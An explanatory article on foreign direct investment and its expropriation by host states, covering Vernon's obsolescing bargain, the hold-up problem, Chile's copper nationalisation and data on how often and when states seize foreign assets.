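# Expropriation of Foreign Investment and the Obsolescing Bargain

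## Foreign direct investment, expropriation and why promises to investors are hard to enforce

Foreign direct investment is investment abroad that gives the investor lasting control or influence over a business, such as a mine, a factory or a telephone network. Statisticians usually require the investor to hold at least a tenth of the voting shares, which distinguishes direct investment from simply owning foreign stocks and bonds. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes direct investment as a way to create stable and long-lasting relationships between economies. But it also puts valuable and often immovable assets under the authority of a foreign government. Expropriation is a state's taking of property, either openly by decree or gradually through taxes, rules and forced renegotiation.

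Suppose a company is deciding whether to open a copper mine. Construction would cost $100 million, and we can assume that shafts and roads in a remote valley have no scrap value. Once open, the mine would earn $30 million a year and cost $10 million a year to run, leaving $20 million a year for twenty years. At an interest rate of just under 8 per cent, those payments are worth $200 million on the day of the decision, twice the construction cost. The host state, where the investment is located, controls the ore and grants the licence. If the two sides agree to split the gain of $100 million evenly, the host gets a royalty of $5 million a year, worth $50 million today. The company keeps $15 million a year, worth $150 million, which pays back the construction cost and leaves a gain of $50 million.

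The company can walk away until it builds the mine. After that, its 100 is sunk capital, meaning money already spent on assets that nobody can move, or resell elsewhere for close to what they cost. If the government then raises the royalty from 5 to 19, the company earns only 1 a year on its 100, but it keeps digging because closing the mine would lose that too. A sunk asset's quasi-rent is what it earns above the minimum needed to keep it running. Here the quasi-rent is the full 20 a year, and the host government can take nearly all of it without stopping production. Raymond Vernon, an American economist, called a deal whose terms turn against the investor in this way an "obsolescing bargain".

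### Ways of taking a mine

The plainest way for a state to expropriate an investment is by decree. UNCTAD's *Expropriation* (2012), a guide for treaty negotiators from the United Nations trade and development body, defines direct expropriation as the transfer of legal title to the property or its physical seizure. In a nationalisation, a state takes over an industry or a whole economy, as happened in the revolutions in Russia and Mexico and again during decolonisation. A government can also expropriate a single firm, or one plot of land for a road.

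Other methods are made to look like deals. In a forced sale, the government orders the company to sell its shares, typically to the state or to local buyers. In a forced renegotiation, a minister reopens the licence and threatens the company with consequences if it refuses to sign. *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) lists both as kinds of forced divestment, along with outright expropriation and extra-legal acts, but it counts a renegotiation only if ownership changes hands. The jump in the royalty from 5 to 19 would not count, although the company loses nearly everything it was promised.

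Creeping expropriation is a series of government measures that together destroy an investment's value or the owner's control over it, though no single measure amounts to a taking. A government might raise the royalty, then withhold an export permit, then appoint a manager. UNCTAD treats this as a form of indirect expropriation, in which the owner keeps the title but loses all or almost all of the investment's value or control over it. Such measures are hard to distinguish from ordinary government action. A health or environmental rule that a state adopts in good faith and applies to everyone will generally not count as expropriation, even if it costs a foreign firm a great deal. Taxes are also hard to classify. Thomas and Worrall point out that Britain changed its basic tax rate on North Sea oil several times between 1978 and 1982, taking it from 45 to 75 per cent. Few people would call that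 expropriation, but it had a similar financial effect on companies that had already built their platforms.

### The law, and its limits

International law gives states a sovereign right to take property, including foreign property, if they act for a public purpose, without discrimination, under due process of law and with compensation. States have long disagreed about the compensation. Capital-exporting countries, especially the United States, wanted it to be "prompt, adequate and effective", which in practice means paid without delay, in reasonable relation to market value, and in convertible currency. Many capital-importing countries preferred "appropriate" compensation, which on some readings can be much less than market value. On the day the copper mine opens, the company's stake has a market value of 150, but a government that based compensation on what the company had spent would offer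 100.

UN General Assembly Resolution 1803 (XVII), on permanent sovereignty over natural resources, called for "appropriate" compensation, a looser standard than "prompt, adequate and effective" compensation. It also said that states shall observe freely made investment agreements in good faith. The Assembly adopted it in December 1962 by 87 votes to 2, with 12 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Permanent Sovereignty over Natural Resources*. A 1974 Assembly resolution favoured host states much more, leaving disputes over compensation to the nationalising state's courts, under its own law. In *Banco Nacional de Cuba v. Sabbatino* (1964), which arose from Cuba's seizures, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that some newly independent states doubted whether rules they had never consented to could bind them, and that hardly any question in international law divided opinion as much as the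 limits on expropriation. Investment treaties, most of which adopt the stricter standard, have since made this debate much less important in practice, as the OECD observes, and disputes have moved from nationalisation to regulation.

A well-drafted contract protects a company less against a host state than against another private firm. A court can order a private firm in breach to pay, and can seize its assets if it doesn't. A host state makes the law under which the mine operates and commands the police who would have to enforce a judgment. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal (2015), in *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*, review the usual remedies. The parties can choose the law of New York or London, but neither jurisdiction can impose substantial penalties on the host. They can also add a stability clause, which freezes taxes and other terms, typically for 20 to 60 years. Mongolia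 allowed such agreements in a very liberal minerals law of 1997, and in 2006, during a boom in resource prices, it introduced a windfall profits tax.

The company can't count on its home courts either. In *Sabbatino*, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to examine a recognised foreign government's taking of property on its own territory where no treaty or other clear agreement set the governing law, even if the owner alleged a breach of international law. The Court also noted that a ruling on who owns the property only has an effect if the property ends up in the United States. Such a ruling might therefore help a company recover a cargo of copper shipped there, but not the mine itself.

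This can happen even when the government starts in good faith. It may want the mine, and before construction it would gladly bind itself to its promises if it could. But it faces a commitment problem, in which a party cannot make a believable promise because both sides can foresee that it will gain by breaking it.

### Hold-up and the investment that never happens

The same difficulty arises between private firms, where economists call it the hold-up problem. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates it with a printing press, which its owner installs for a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run and would earn the equivalent of $1,000 a day if moved elsewhere. Subtracting both from the agreed price leaves a quasi-rent of $3,000 a day. If a second publisher at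 the same location would pay $3,500, the first can break the agreement and offer just above that, gaining nearly $2,000 a day, and the owner does best to accept. Without the second publisher, the first could take almost the whole $3,000. A mine owner is similarly without an alternative, because only one government can license the mine.

Their favoured remedy is common ownership. If the publisher owns the press, there is no separate owner for it to hold up. But a company and a country cannot merge. The closest alternative is a jointly owned mining company, but Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal argue that it would not help, because the host could still threaten to withdraw the right to operate unless it got more of the shares.

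So far this only moves money from one pocket to another. The loss to both sides comes earlier, when the investor sees what is coming and builds less. Grout (1984), in *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts*, worked this out for a firm and a trade union that bargain over wages without a binding contract. If the union has any power at all, the firm invests less than it would under a binding contract, and it behaves as if capital cost more than its actual price. A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Let *p* be the purchase price of a unit of capital, *s* its resale value, and β the share that the other side can extract, after the investment, of everything above resale value. The investor then acts as if each unit cost

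*p* + [β / (1 − β)] × (*p* − *s*).

If the investor can resell the capital at full price, the second term is zero and the problem disappears. If the capital has no resale value and the other side can extract half, capital in effect costs twice as much.

Suppose the company can choose the size of the mine, and an investment of *I* brings in receipts worth 20√*I* after running costs. Investing 100 yields 200, as before, and also maximizes the net gain, since the last unit spent adds exactly one unit of receipts. The table compares bargaining after construction with a binding contract, under which the company always invests 100 and the host gets the same share of the net gain.

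| Host's share (β) | Company invests | Host gets | Host gets, binding contract | Company's profit | Company's profit, binding contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1/4 | 56.25 | 37.5 | 25 | 56.25 | 75 |
| 1/2 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 3/4 | 6.25 | 37.5 | 75 | 6.25 | 25 |

Without a binding contract, the company is worse off whenever the host has any bargaining power. A weak host gains, because it gets part of the money meant to repay construction, but a strong host loses, because hardly anyone builds. Grout proves that a turning point between gain and loss exists in general, and with these numbers it is a host share of one half. A government that can simply seize the mine has a share close to 1, and at that share so little is built that there is almost nothing to seize.

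Economists still disagree about how much underinvestment results from hold-up between private firms, since a contract such as an option to deliver a fixed quantity at a fixed price can sometimes restore the right incentives. Those contracts need a court that can verify delivery and enforce payment, so they give little protection to an investor whose counterparty is the state.

### Why a known ending spoils everything

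A host's desire for more investment later won't deter it from expropriating if both sides know when their dealings will end. Suppose they expect ten projects, one after another, each needing fresh capital from the company. At the tenth, the host has no further investment to lose, so it would seize the project, and the company, foreseeing this, doesn't build it. The host's only reason to spare the ninth was the prospect of a tenth, so it would seize the ninth too, and the company doesn't build that either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, rules out the eighth project and so on back to the first. Thomas and Worrall start from the result that with one period, or a known final period, the host would certainly expropriate, and so nobody would invest. Klein and colleagues make the same point about private contracts that rest on trust.

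This reasoning requires a known last round. If there is always a fair chance of another round, the host has something to lose by expropriating in any round. Whether that loss is enough to deter it depends on how much it cares about the future. Economists measure this with the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit received next period. It lies between 0 and 1, and a higher δ means more patience.

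Suppose a plant's machinery wears out every year. Each year the company brings in 10 of new capital and the plant produces 20, of which the host has agreed to take 5. The host could seize all 20 in any year, but the company would then never return. If δ is the value the host places today on 1 received next year, keeping the agreement is worth 5 + 5δ + 5δ² + … = 5/(1 − δ) to the host. That is at least 20 if δ is 0.75 or higher. A host that patient keeps its word without a court. This is a self-enforcing agreement, which each side keeps only because it gains more by keeping it than by breaking it. A larger share would make a less patient host keep the agreement too. If the company gives the host 8 a year, a δ of 0.6 is enough, though the company's own profit falls from 5 to 2. Klein and colleagues describe such payments as a premium against cheating, which must grow as the possible theft gets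 larger and as the end of the relationship gets closer.

Whether an agreement lasts also depends heavily on each party's outside option, which is what it gets if the relationship ends. The calculation above set the host's at zero, as Thomas and Worrall do in their basic model, where the host cannot run the project by itself. If the host could run the plant badly and clear 2 a year, it would need a δ of at least 0.83 to keep the agreement. If it could clear 5 a year alone, it would not keep the agreement however patient it was. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) find a matching condition for employment contracts, which can enforce themselves only if continuing the relationship produces enough surplus over what the two sides would jointly get after a break.

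The copper mine is a harder case than the plant because the company invests all 100 at the beginning. After that, a host that can hire its own engineers needs nothing more from the company to keep the mine running for twenty years. The company can refuse to build another mine, but the host can still run the existing one without it.

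## How bargaining power shifts to the host state once capital is sunk

Raymond Vernon introduced the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a study of large American multinational companies and the governments they dealt with. The book came out of a research project he had coordinated at Harvard since 1965. According to Eden's *The realist adjusts the sails* (2000), the book covered much more than this idea. Vernon applied the idea to natural resources, above all mines and oil fields.

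Before Vernon, the economists Edith Penrose, who wrote about oil concessions in the Middle East in 1959, and Charles Kindleberger of MIT had described such deals as bargains between a single seller and a single buyer. The government controls the deposit, and the company has skills that few others can offer, so no market price settles how they divide the profit. The terms can fall anywhere between the least the company would accept and the most the government would concede. Vernon added an account of which way the terms would move over time, and why.

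In his account the company starts with the upper hand. It can choose among several countries, and it has money, engineers and customers that the government lacks. Nobody knows whether the project will be profitable, so the government offers low taxes and a long concession. The company then sinks its capital in something it cannot move. If the project succeeds, the doubts that justified the generous terms disappear, and the public sees large profits going abroad. Meanwhile local people learn the work, and local firms appear that might replace the foreign one. Eventually, as Eden, Lenway and Schuler explain in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, the government concludes that the company costs the country more than it contributes. It then demands more, perhaps starting with higher taxes, and in the extreme case takes the whole business. A change of government can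 speed this up, but the shift can happen without one.

### The highest tax before and after construction

The copper mine described earlier costs $100 million to build and then makes an operating profit of $20 million a year for twenty years. At the same interest rate as before, the company must keep $10 million a year to recover its investment. Before building, it will therefore accept a tax of at most $10 million a year, half of the operating profit.

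Once the mine is open, the highest tax the company will pay without closing is the whole quasi-rent, 20 a year. That is 10 a year more than it would have accepted before investing, and the difference is the annual cost of the capital it has sunk. The table adds two variations, one where the company doesn't know how good the ore is and one where it can resell some of its equipment.

| Situation ($ million a year) | Operating profit | Company must keep | Highest tax |
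|---|---|---|---|
| Before building, ore proven | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Before building, even chance that the ore is worthless | 20 if the ore is good | 20 | 0 |
| After building, no resale value | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| After building, equipment resells for 20 | 20 | 2 | 18 |

In the second row, the company loses its entire investment of 100 half the time, so a good mine has to be worth 200 to it after tax. The company would build only if the government promised to collect nothing.

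The upper limit of 20 holds only while the existing equipment lasts. A company that pays all its operating profit in tax has no reason to replace a worn-out truck or dig towards new ore. To keep the mine producing after that, the government must either leave the company enough to reinvest or put in the money itself.

### Immobility, risk and know-how

Foreign investors lose their property more often in mining and petroleum than those industries' shares of investment and output would suggest. *Resource Based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies* (Hajzler, 2011) lists explanations that economists have offered, including sunk costs, volatile mineral prices and changes in uncertainty between phases of a project. Vernon's account combines sunk costs, falling uncertainty and local learning. Each of these three can operate without the others, though people often treat them as one.

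In the example, immobility raises the highest tax from 10 to 20 on the day construction ends. This happens even if everyone already knew how good the ore was and nobody in the country can run a mine. If immobility were the only cause of the shift in bargaining power, the best time for a government to seize a mine would be the day it opens, when it has the most years of production left.

The end of uncertainty strengthens the host state because new investors will then accept less generous terms. Before anyone has tested the ore, a company will invest only if it pays no tax. Once the ore has proved good, a second company would accept a tax of 10 to develop an identical, untouched deposit next door. The first company's terms now look far too generous. It earns twice what a safe project would need, and the public doesn't see the failed mines, in the host country or elsewhere, that this profit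 had to cover.

Local know-how raises what the government could earn from the mine if the company left, though it changes neither of the tax limits. Suppose the two sides split evenly whatever they would lose by parting. If the government can't run the mine at all, they would lose the full 20 a year, so each side gets 10. If local engineers could run it and clear 16 a year, parting would cost only 4. The government then gets its 16 plus half of the 4, or 18, and the company gets 2. Training engineers takes years, so growing know-how can explain why terms tighten gradually.

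A host state that can run a mine may still lack bargaining power if the difficult part of the business lies elsewhere. Theodore Moran, in *Nuevo trato a las materias primas*, argued that power goes to whoever controls the stage that newcomers find hardest to enter. The United Fruit Company sold many of its plantations in Guatemala and Panama but kept control of shipping and distribution, which left independent growers to absorb the swings in demand. In aluminium, the obstacle was the huge cost of smelters and power stations, which even a country with rich bauxite had to finance. In copper and oil, the hardest stage was extraction, and host governments did well. Figures that Moran took from Vernon put Chile's share of the foreign copper companies' profits at 16 per cent in 1930, 58 per cent in 1950 and 69 per cent in 1964. The mines were already immovable in 1930, so immobility alone can't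 explain the increase.

### Chilean copper

Moran, an American political scientist, made Chile the standard case. *Multinational Corporations and the Politics of Dependence* (Moran 1975) traced the takeover of the copper mines to a reaction against *dependencia*, the sense that decisions made abroad settled the nation's fate. Two American companies dominated the industry. Anaconda owned Chuquicamata, the world's largest open-pit copper mine, and the smaller El Salvador mine. Kennecott owned El Teniente, the world's largest underground copper mine. In the late 1950s, taxes and fees from the large mines supplied over 80 per cent of the government's foreign-currency revenue, according to Edwards (2025) in *Expropriation Without Compensation*.

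Chile's terms tightened unevenly. In 1955 the government sought more copper through a new law that replaced a flat 65 per cent tax on profits with one that started at 75 per cent and fell to 50 per cent for a company that doubled its output. In effect, the government rewarded new investment by lowering taxes on existing investment. Anaconda responded, but Kennecott mostly did not. Between 1945 and 1965 Anaconda invested $347 million in Chile and Kennecott $53 million, according to Simpson (2011), in *How Kennecott Succeeded in a Long-term Plan to Cut its Losses*, a blog history that appears to draw on Moran's research. By the mid-1960s Anaconda got 67 per cent of its earnings from Chile, and Kennecott 13 per cent.

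By the late 1950s, Kennecott's El Teniente mine in Chile needed a large investment to keep its output from declining. Robert Haldeman, who ran the company's Chilean operations, later recalled thinking that nationalisation was only a matter of time, and the company saw that Chileans were quickly becoming able to run the mine themselves. It decided to expand the mine only if it could avoid risking its own capital.

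President Eduardo Frei won the 1964 election on a promise of "Chileanization", the purchase of 51 per cent of the large mines by the state. Kennecott surprised his negotiators by volunteering to sell. Chile paid $80 million for its 51 per cent, and Kennecott lent the money back to the mine for the expansion, with repayment guaranteed by the Chilean state. The U.S. government's Export-Import Bank lent another $110 million. The two sides also agreed to raise the mine's book value from $72 million to $285 million. Simpson reports that Kennecott's tax rate fell from over 80 per cent to 44 per cent, and that the company kept the management of the mine for at least ten years. Kennecott had been keeping less than $20 of every $100 of profit before tax. After the deal it was entitled to 49 per cent of the $56 left after tax, or about $27, from a mine due to produce almost two-thirds more.

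Kennecott also arranged for others to lose money if Chile broke the deal. It insured the $80 million with a U.S. government agency, for more than the book value of its whole Chilean business before the revaluation, and put the loans under New York law. It then signed long-term sales contracts with customers in Europe and Asia and sold the right to collect on them to European banks and Japanese institutions for $45 million. Haldeman said that nobody could expropriate the company without "upsetting relations to customers, creditors, and governments on three continents".

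Anaconda at first refused to sell its main mines and promised to raise production instead. Then the price of copper rose from 31 cents a pound in 1964 to 47.5 cents in 1969, and the Chilean left argued that the state would have kept the whole windfall if it had owned the mines outright. In 1969 Anaconda sold 51 per cent of Chuquicamata and El Salvador for about $175 million in promissory notes payable over twelve years, as Fleming (1973) recounts in *The Nationalization of Chile's Large Copper Companies in Contemporary Interstate Relations*. It also gave Chile an option to buy the rest from 1973.

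In Chile's 1970 presidential election, Salvador Allende, a socialist, and Radomiro Tomic, the candidate of President Frei's party, both called for immediate and complete nationalisation, and together they won about 65 per cent of the vote. Allende became president and proposed a constitutional amendment, because an amendment would cancel the contracts of the 1960s, which an ordinary law might not. Congress approved it unanimously on 11 July 1971. CIA analysts thought dropping Frei's agreements would benefit Chile particularly in 1971–73, when heavy payments were due on the expansion loans and the purchase from Anaconda.

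### How Chile calculated the compensation

The amendment promised "adequate" compensation and started from book value, which is roughly what the companies had spent on their assets, less depreciation. The Comptroller General, who headed an autonomous state audit office, then subtracted the value of the ore, equipment in bad repair and any revaluation since 1964, which removed most of the increase that Frei had granted Kennecott. The president could also deduct "excessive" profits going back to 1955. Allende set the threshold at 12 per cent of book value a year. His officials had suggested 10 per cent, and he hoped the higher figure would placate the companies and Washington. The following table is based on the results Edwards gives.

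| Mine and American owner ($ million) | Book value | Ore, faulty equipment, revaluation | Excess profits | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chuquicamata (Anaconda) | 242.0 | 18.5 | 300.0 | −76.5 |
| El Salvador (Anaconda) | 68.4 | 6.0 | 64.0 | −1.6 |
| El Teniente (Kennecott) | 318.8 | 219.2 | 410.0 | −310.4 |

On these figures the three mines owed Chile money. Two newer mines were due compensation, with $10 million for Exótica, also owned by Anaconda, and $18.3 million for Andina, which belonged to a third American company, Cerro. Kennecott protested that the excess profits charged to El Teniente exceeded all the income it had received from the mine since 1955, which it put at $253 million. A special tribunal ruled that it could not review the president's figure. According to the essay collection *Chile*, the president of Chile's Supreme Court dissented, holding that the amendment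 gave the tribunal that power.

Edwards finds several faults in the calculation. Codelco, the state copper company, put Kennecott's average profit at 34.8 per cent a year in Chile and 10 per cent elsewhere. But some of its annual figures, including one above 200 per cent, were recent profits divided by the mine's old book value. Kennecott was also at a disadvantage because it had invested cautiously, and a smaller investment makes the rate of profit higher.

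The calculation also made no allowance for risk. By Edwards's formula, an investor who would accept 11.6 per cent at home, and who sees a one in ten chance each year that the host will seize the business and pay half its value, needs about 17.5 per cent abroad to do equally well. Some of the "excess" was therefore payment for the risk that Chile would seize the mines, as it did. When Edwards raises the limit of normal profit to 14 per cent and uses values closer to market prices, he gets positive compensation for all three mines, between $85 million and $182 million in total. For El Teniente, however, the lower of his two estimates depends on honouring the 1967 revaluation, which a Chilean who thought that Frei had overpaid would not have accepted.

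General Augusto Pinochet overthrew Allende in September 1973, and the new military junta compensated the companies. In 1974 it settled with Anaconda for $253 million, against a claim of $325 million, and with Kennecott for $68 million, against a claim of $276 million. Cerro received slightly more than it had claimed. Eden and colleagues, citing an earlier study by Moran, write that Kennecott's alliances won it nearly full compensation while Anaconda got nothing. The settlements don't support this when measured against the companies' claims, since Anaconda recovered 78 per cent and Kennecott 25 per cent. Kennecott did much better by another measure, because its $68 million was close to the entire mine's book value of $72 million before the revaluation. It had also risked little of its own capital in the expansion, so it had less to recover.

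Although the junta was friendly to foreign capital, it kept the mines. Fortin, in *The Copper Policy of the Chilean Junta*, suggests several reasons, including the military's view of copper as a strategic resource and the popularity of nationalisation among Chileans of every party. By then Chile could also run the mines without Anaconda and Kennecott, which had built up an experienced local staff, as the journalist Norman Gall reported. Between 1976 and 1979 Codelco earned an average of 27 per cent a year on its invested capital. For new mines, however, the junta guaranteed investors a fixed tax rate for ten years and free repatriation of profits, and in two contracts it let companies carry losses forward for thirty years. Anaconda itself came back and bought the rights to a large undeveloped deposit. The junta made these concessions where Chile still needed foreign capital, much as Vernon's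 argument implies.

### Repeated bargaining over policy

By the early 2000s, most scholars of international business thought Vernon's model was no longer useful. Few governments still screened foreign investors and many competed for them, and researchers doing case studies kept finding companies whose terms had held, especially in manufacturing. Eden and colleagues proposed replacing it with the political bargaining model, which kept Vernon's basic elements (each side's goals, resources and constraints) but dropped his assumptions that the central bargain is about entry and that it must then decay.

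In their model, companies and governments bargain repeatedly over policies such as taxes, trade rules and regulation, usually for a whole industry. A company offers assets it can move, such as technology, skills or connections, while a government offers assets it can't move, such as ore, a location or a large market. The value of each offer depends on how much the other side wants it and what alternatives are available. Constraints limit how much of its power each side can use. A government may have signed investment treaties or made promises to other firms, and it has to answer to voters. A company may have contracts that stop it from leaving. The two sides' goals can differ without being opposed, so both may gain.

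The bargaining model can include more than two players. Eden and Molot (2002), in *Insiders, outsiders and host country bargains*, studied the Canadian car industry, where Ford, General Motors and Chrysler had been established for decades when Honda, Toyota and Hyundai built plants in the 1980s. The American firms then bargained with the government over how to treat the newcomers, although all six companies were foreign. Vernon's account of one company facing one state leaves out this kind of bargaining. It also does not fit Chile in 1955 well, where Anaconda did most of the bargaining over the new tax law and Kennecott benefited from it while investing little.

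The two models also measure success differently. Studies of the obsolescing bargain usually measured it by the share of ownership that the company retained. By that measure Kennecott lost heavily in 1967, when it sold control of El Teniente, yet it came away with a larger share of the profit. In the political bargaining model, the winner is the side that got closer to its goals. This model can also account for companies that regain bargaining power after sinking their capital. When Canada introduced its National Energy Program, foreign oil companies enlisted the U.S. government, moved drilling rigs abroad and cancelled new investments, and according to a study that Eden and colleagues cite, they defeated the program.

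This flexibility makes the newer model harder to test. It implies that the side with more actual bargaining power will win, but often we can tell which side that was only from the outcome. Vernon's version is easier to test because it specifies in advance when a company should expect trouble, which is after it has sunk its capital and the project has succeeded. Eden and colleagues keep his version as a useful but rare special case. Vernon expected such cases to become more common. In his last book, published in 1998, he treated the good relations of the 1990s as a lull and predicted that governments would again ask the companies on their territory, "What have you done for me lately?" A few years later, Eden and colleagues pointed to Russia and Venezuela, whose governments had recently retaliated against foreign companies.

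## How often states take foreign assets, and when

Vernon expected more confrontations, while many of his critics thought that era was over. Most later work builds on the count in Kobrin's *Foreign enterprise and forced divestment in LDCs* (1980). As Thomas and Worrall report his figures, governments in 76 developing countries forced owners to give up at least 1,535 foreign firms between 1960 and 1976. The book value of these firms was 4.4 per cent of the foreign-owned stock in those countries at the end of 1976 (3.3 per cent without agriculture), or about a quarter of one per cent a year over the seventeen years.

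### What counts as a taking

Counting expropriated firms gives small firms the same weight as large ones. Anaconda's copper business in Chile counts as one firm, and so does each of the 233 tea estates that Sri Lanka's government took. Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, uses this comparison to explain why Kobrin preferred to count "acts". An act is the forced divestment of any number of firms in one industry, in one country, in one year, so the tea estates count as one act if Sri Lanka took them all in the same year.

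Kobrin searched published sources for four kinds of taking: formal expropriation, intervention, forced sale, and renegotiation that transfers ownership. Tax increases alone don't count. Michael Minor later extended the list to 1985. Andersson (1989) used the combined data in *Foreign Direct Investment in Competing Host Countries* and thought the data probably missed some forced sales. The totals are also inexact. Andersson has 574 acts for 1960–85 and Kennedy has 598, from essentially the same database. Andersson's total of about 1,550 firms for 1960–85 is barely higher than Kobrin's for 1960–76, a difference that seems too small given the takings of the late 1970s.

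Of the more than 300 regimes that ruled the 79 countries in Kennedy's study, 28 accounted for 374 of the 598 acts of expropriation. All 28 took foreign firms in every major sector of the economy, from banking to manufacturing. Most had come to power by force, or after a violent struggle for independence, in countries where foreigners had dominated the economy or the army. Kennedy sees these mass expropriations as a reaction against dependence on foreigners in general. The obsolescing bargain doesn't explain them well, because a government that takes everything takes new investments as well as old ones.

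The obsolescing bargain fits the selective takings better. Drawing on Kobrin, Andersson reports that governments tended to choose mature businesses that used easily copied technology and had trained local managers. About three-quarters of the acts involved wholly owned subsidiaries. Natural resources made up 31 per cent of the acts in 1960–79 and manufacturing 27 per cent, but there were many more manufacturing firms, so a given factory was less likely to be taken than a given mine.

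### Williams's higher figure

Another estimate from the same era is more than four times as high. M. L. Williams calculated in 1975 that developing countries had taken nearly 20 per cent of foreign assets without compensation between 1956 and 1972. Most of that was in Cuba, where Fidel Castro's government seized foreign property in 1959 and 1960. The other developing countries together therefore took less than 10 per cent of foreign assets.

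Kobrin's data seem to leave out Cuba. Kennedy names his 28 mass expropriators, and Castro's government isn't among them, although few fit the description better.

The two percentages also have different denominators. Eaton and Gersovitz (1982), in *A Theory of Expropriation and Deviations From Perfect Capital Mobility*, describe Williams's as the value of all foreign investment that existed in developing countries in 1956 or arrived by 1972. Kobrin used the stock at the end of 1976, which years of new investment had enlarged, so the seizures of the 1960s were a smaller share of it. Two other choices raise Kobrin's figure relative to Williams's. Kobrin included compensated takings, which Williams left out, and his denominator covers only countries that had taken something. Nobody can convert one figure into the other without the underlying data, but the risk of expropriation for an investor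 outside Cuba was clearly well below one in five.

Expropriation risk can matter even when few expropriations occur. Eaton and Gersovitz point out that if investors foresaw everything, no government would ever expropriate, and the only loss would be investment that never happened. This loss seems to be large. In *Expropriation Risk and FDI in Developing Countries*, Akhtaruzzaman, Berg and Hajzler (2017) compared 83 developing economies from 1984 onwards and found that a one-standard-deviation fall in expropriation risk was associated with 72 per cent more foreign direct investment. No other institutional feature they measured, including corruption and democratic accountability, had nearly as large an effect.

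### The wave of the 1970s and its end

Almost three-quarters of the acts of expropriation in Andersson's data for 1960–85 took place from 1968 to 1976, with a peak of 83 in 1975. Oil operations changed hands especially fast. A United Nations report found that foreign majority ownership or control of these operations went from the rule to the exception in OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, between 1970 and mid-1974.

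Expropriations then declined. The table shows Andersson's figures beside a later series from *Government Corruption and Foreign Direct Investment Under the Threat of Expropriation* (Hajzler and Rosborough, 2016), which follows Kobrin's definition.

| Period | Acts | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–76 | about 414 | 46 |
| 1977–79 | about 48 | 16 |
| 1990–2006 | 46 | 3 |
| 2007–14 | 116 | 14.5 |

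Kennedy summarises four reasons Kobrin suggested for the fall. By 1976, governments had already nationalised almost all of the most sensitive industries, such as oil and mining. Memories of colonial rule were fading. Officials had learned to control foreign companies through regulation, so they no longer needed to own them. After the oil shocks, countries with growing debts needed foreign capital too much to scare off investors.

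The shortage of targets explains the decline in oil takings well, but Andersson notes that takings fell at about the same time in other sectors, where many foreign firms remained. He also points to competition between host countries. When most countries are nationalising, a company that avoids one of them has few safer places to go, so each government loses little investment by joining in. When most have stopped, a government that continues loses projects to its neighbours. Widespread nationalisation and almost none can therefore both be stable, and a modest change in circumstances can shift the world from one to the other. This would explain why nationalisations rose and fell so suddenly.

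Andersson's statistical test of when countries stopped expropriating gave tentative support to this idea. It also suggested that falling commodity prices and cheap foreign loans played a part. A government that could borrow dollars in the late 1970s had less need to seize companies to keep them from sending dollars home. This can be reconciled with Kobrin's view that debt restrained governments. Cheap credit at first removes a motive for seizure, and the debts it leaves later make new investment more valuable.

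In the early 1990s researchers disagreed about whether the wave of expropriations would return. Kennedy (1992) warned that it could, particularly if governments under pressure from creditors sold oil, telephone and banking companies back to foreigners. Minor (1994) extended Kobrin's data on expropriations to 1992 and concluded that expropriation was unlikely to return soon, since developing countries were privatising state companies and many now protected foreign investors by law.

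Minor's conclusion held for about a decade. Hajzler and Rosborough found 162 acts of expropriation in 44 countries between 1990 and 2014. The number rose until 2010 and declined from 2011. Resource industries, mainly mining and petroleum, accounted for 44 per cent of the acts and public utilities for 11 per cent. Venezuela carried out almost a quarter, but the pattern over time looks much the same without it. The average for 2007–14 was close to that of the late 1970s but far below the earlier peak. Some of the increase may come from better sources, since Hajzler and Rosborough could use published arbitration claims that Kobrin didn't have.

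### Booms or slumps

Economists disagree about whether a government is most likely to seize an investment out of opportunism during a boom, when there is most to take, or out of desperation during a slump, when it most needs the money. Tomz and Wright (2008), in *Sovereign Theft*, show that the timing depends on how much worse a government considers a bad year than a good one.

In their model, a country produces an output *Y*, and foreign owners are entitled to a share *φ* of it. If the government honours the agreement it also receives a "prize" *P*, which is the value of staying on good terms with investors. It expropriates if

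*U*(*Y*) > *U*((1 − *φ*)*Y*) + *P*,

where *U* measures how much the government values what the country consumes. A number γ, called risk aversion, sets the shape of *U*. At γ = 0, an extra dollar is worth the same in any year. The higher γ is, the more an extra dollar is worth in a poor year compared with a rich one.

Suppose a country's only income comes from a mine that is half owned by a foreign company and earns 40 in a boom and 10 in a slump. Seizing the company's half brings the government an extra 20 in the boom and 5 in the slump. The table shows what these gains are worth to the government. Each row measures value on its own scale, so values can be compared only within a row.

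| Risk aversion (γ) | Value of seizing in the boom | Value of seizing in the slump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.1 |

A government whose relative risk aversion, γ, is below 1 is more tempted to expropriate in good times, out of opportunism, and one with γ above 1 is more tempted in a slump, out of desperation. If γ is exactly 1, the state of the economy doesn't affect the temptation. By contrast, a borrower owes the same amount on a loan in good and bad years, so any risk-averse government is more tempted to default in a slump.

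Tomz and Wright compiled a record of expropriations and sovereign defaults from 1929 to 2004. They searched historical sources for expropriations before 1960 and added them to the lists by Kobrin, Minor and Hajzler. For each year, they counted the countries that expropriated any foreign direct investment and those that began defaulting on private foreign lenders. Their count of expropriating countries therefore doesn't reflect how many firms each government seized.

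Defaults and expropriations came in separate waves. Defaults were most common in the 1930s and the 1980s, both times of hardship in developing countries, while expropriations peaked in the 1970s, with smaller rises in the 1960s and at the end of the period. If desperation were the usual motive for expropriation, the waves should have coincided. The 1970s were a boom for many developing countries, especially commodity exporters, which suggests opportunism instead. But expropriations began to increase before commodity prices soared, and Tomz and Wright call the evidence for opportunism imperfect. Another possible explanation they mention is that direct investment made up more of what developing countries owed to foreigners in the 1970s, so there was more of it to seize, whereas in the 1980s, when they defaulted, they owed more to banks.

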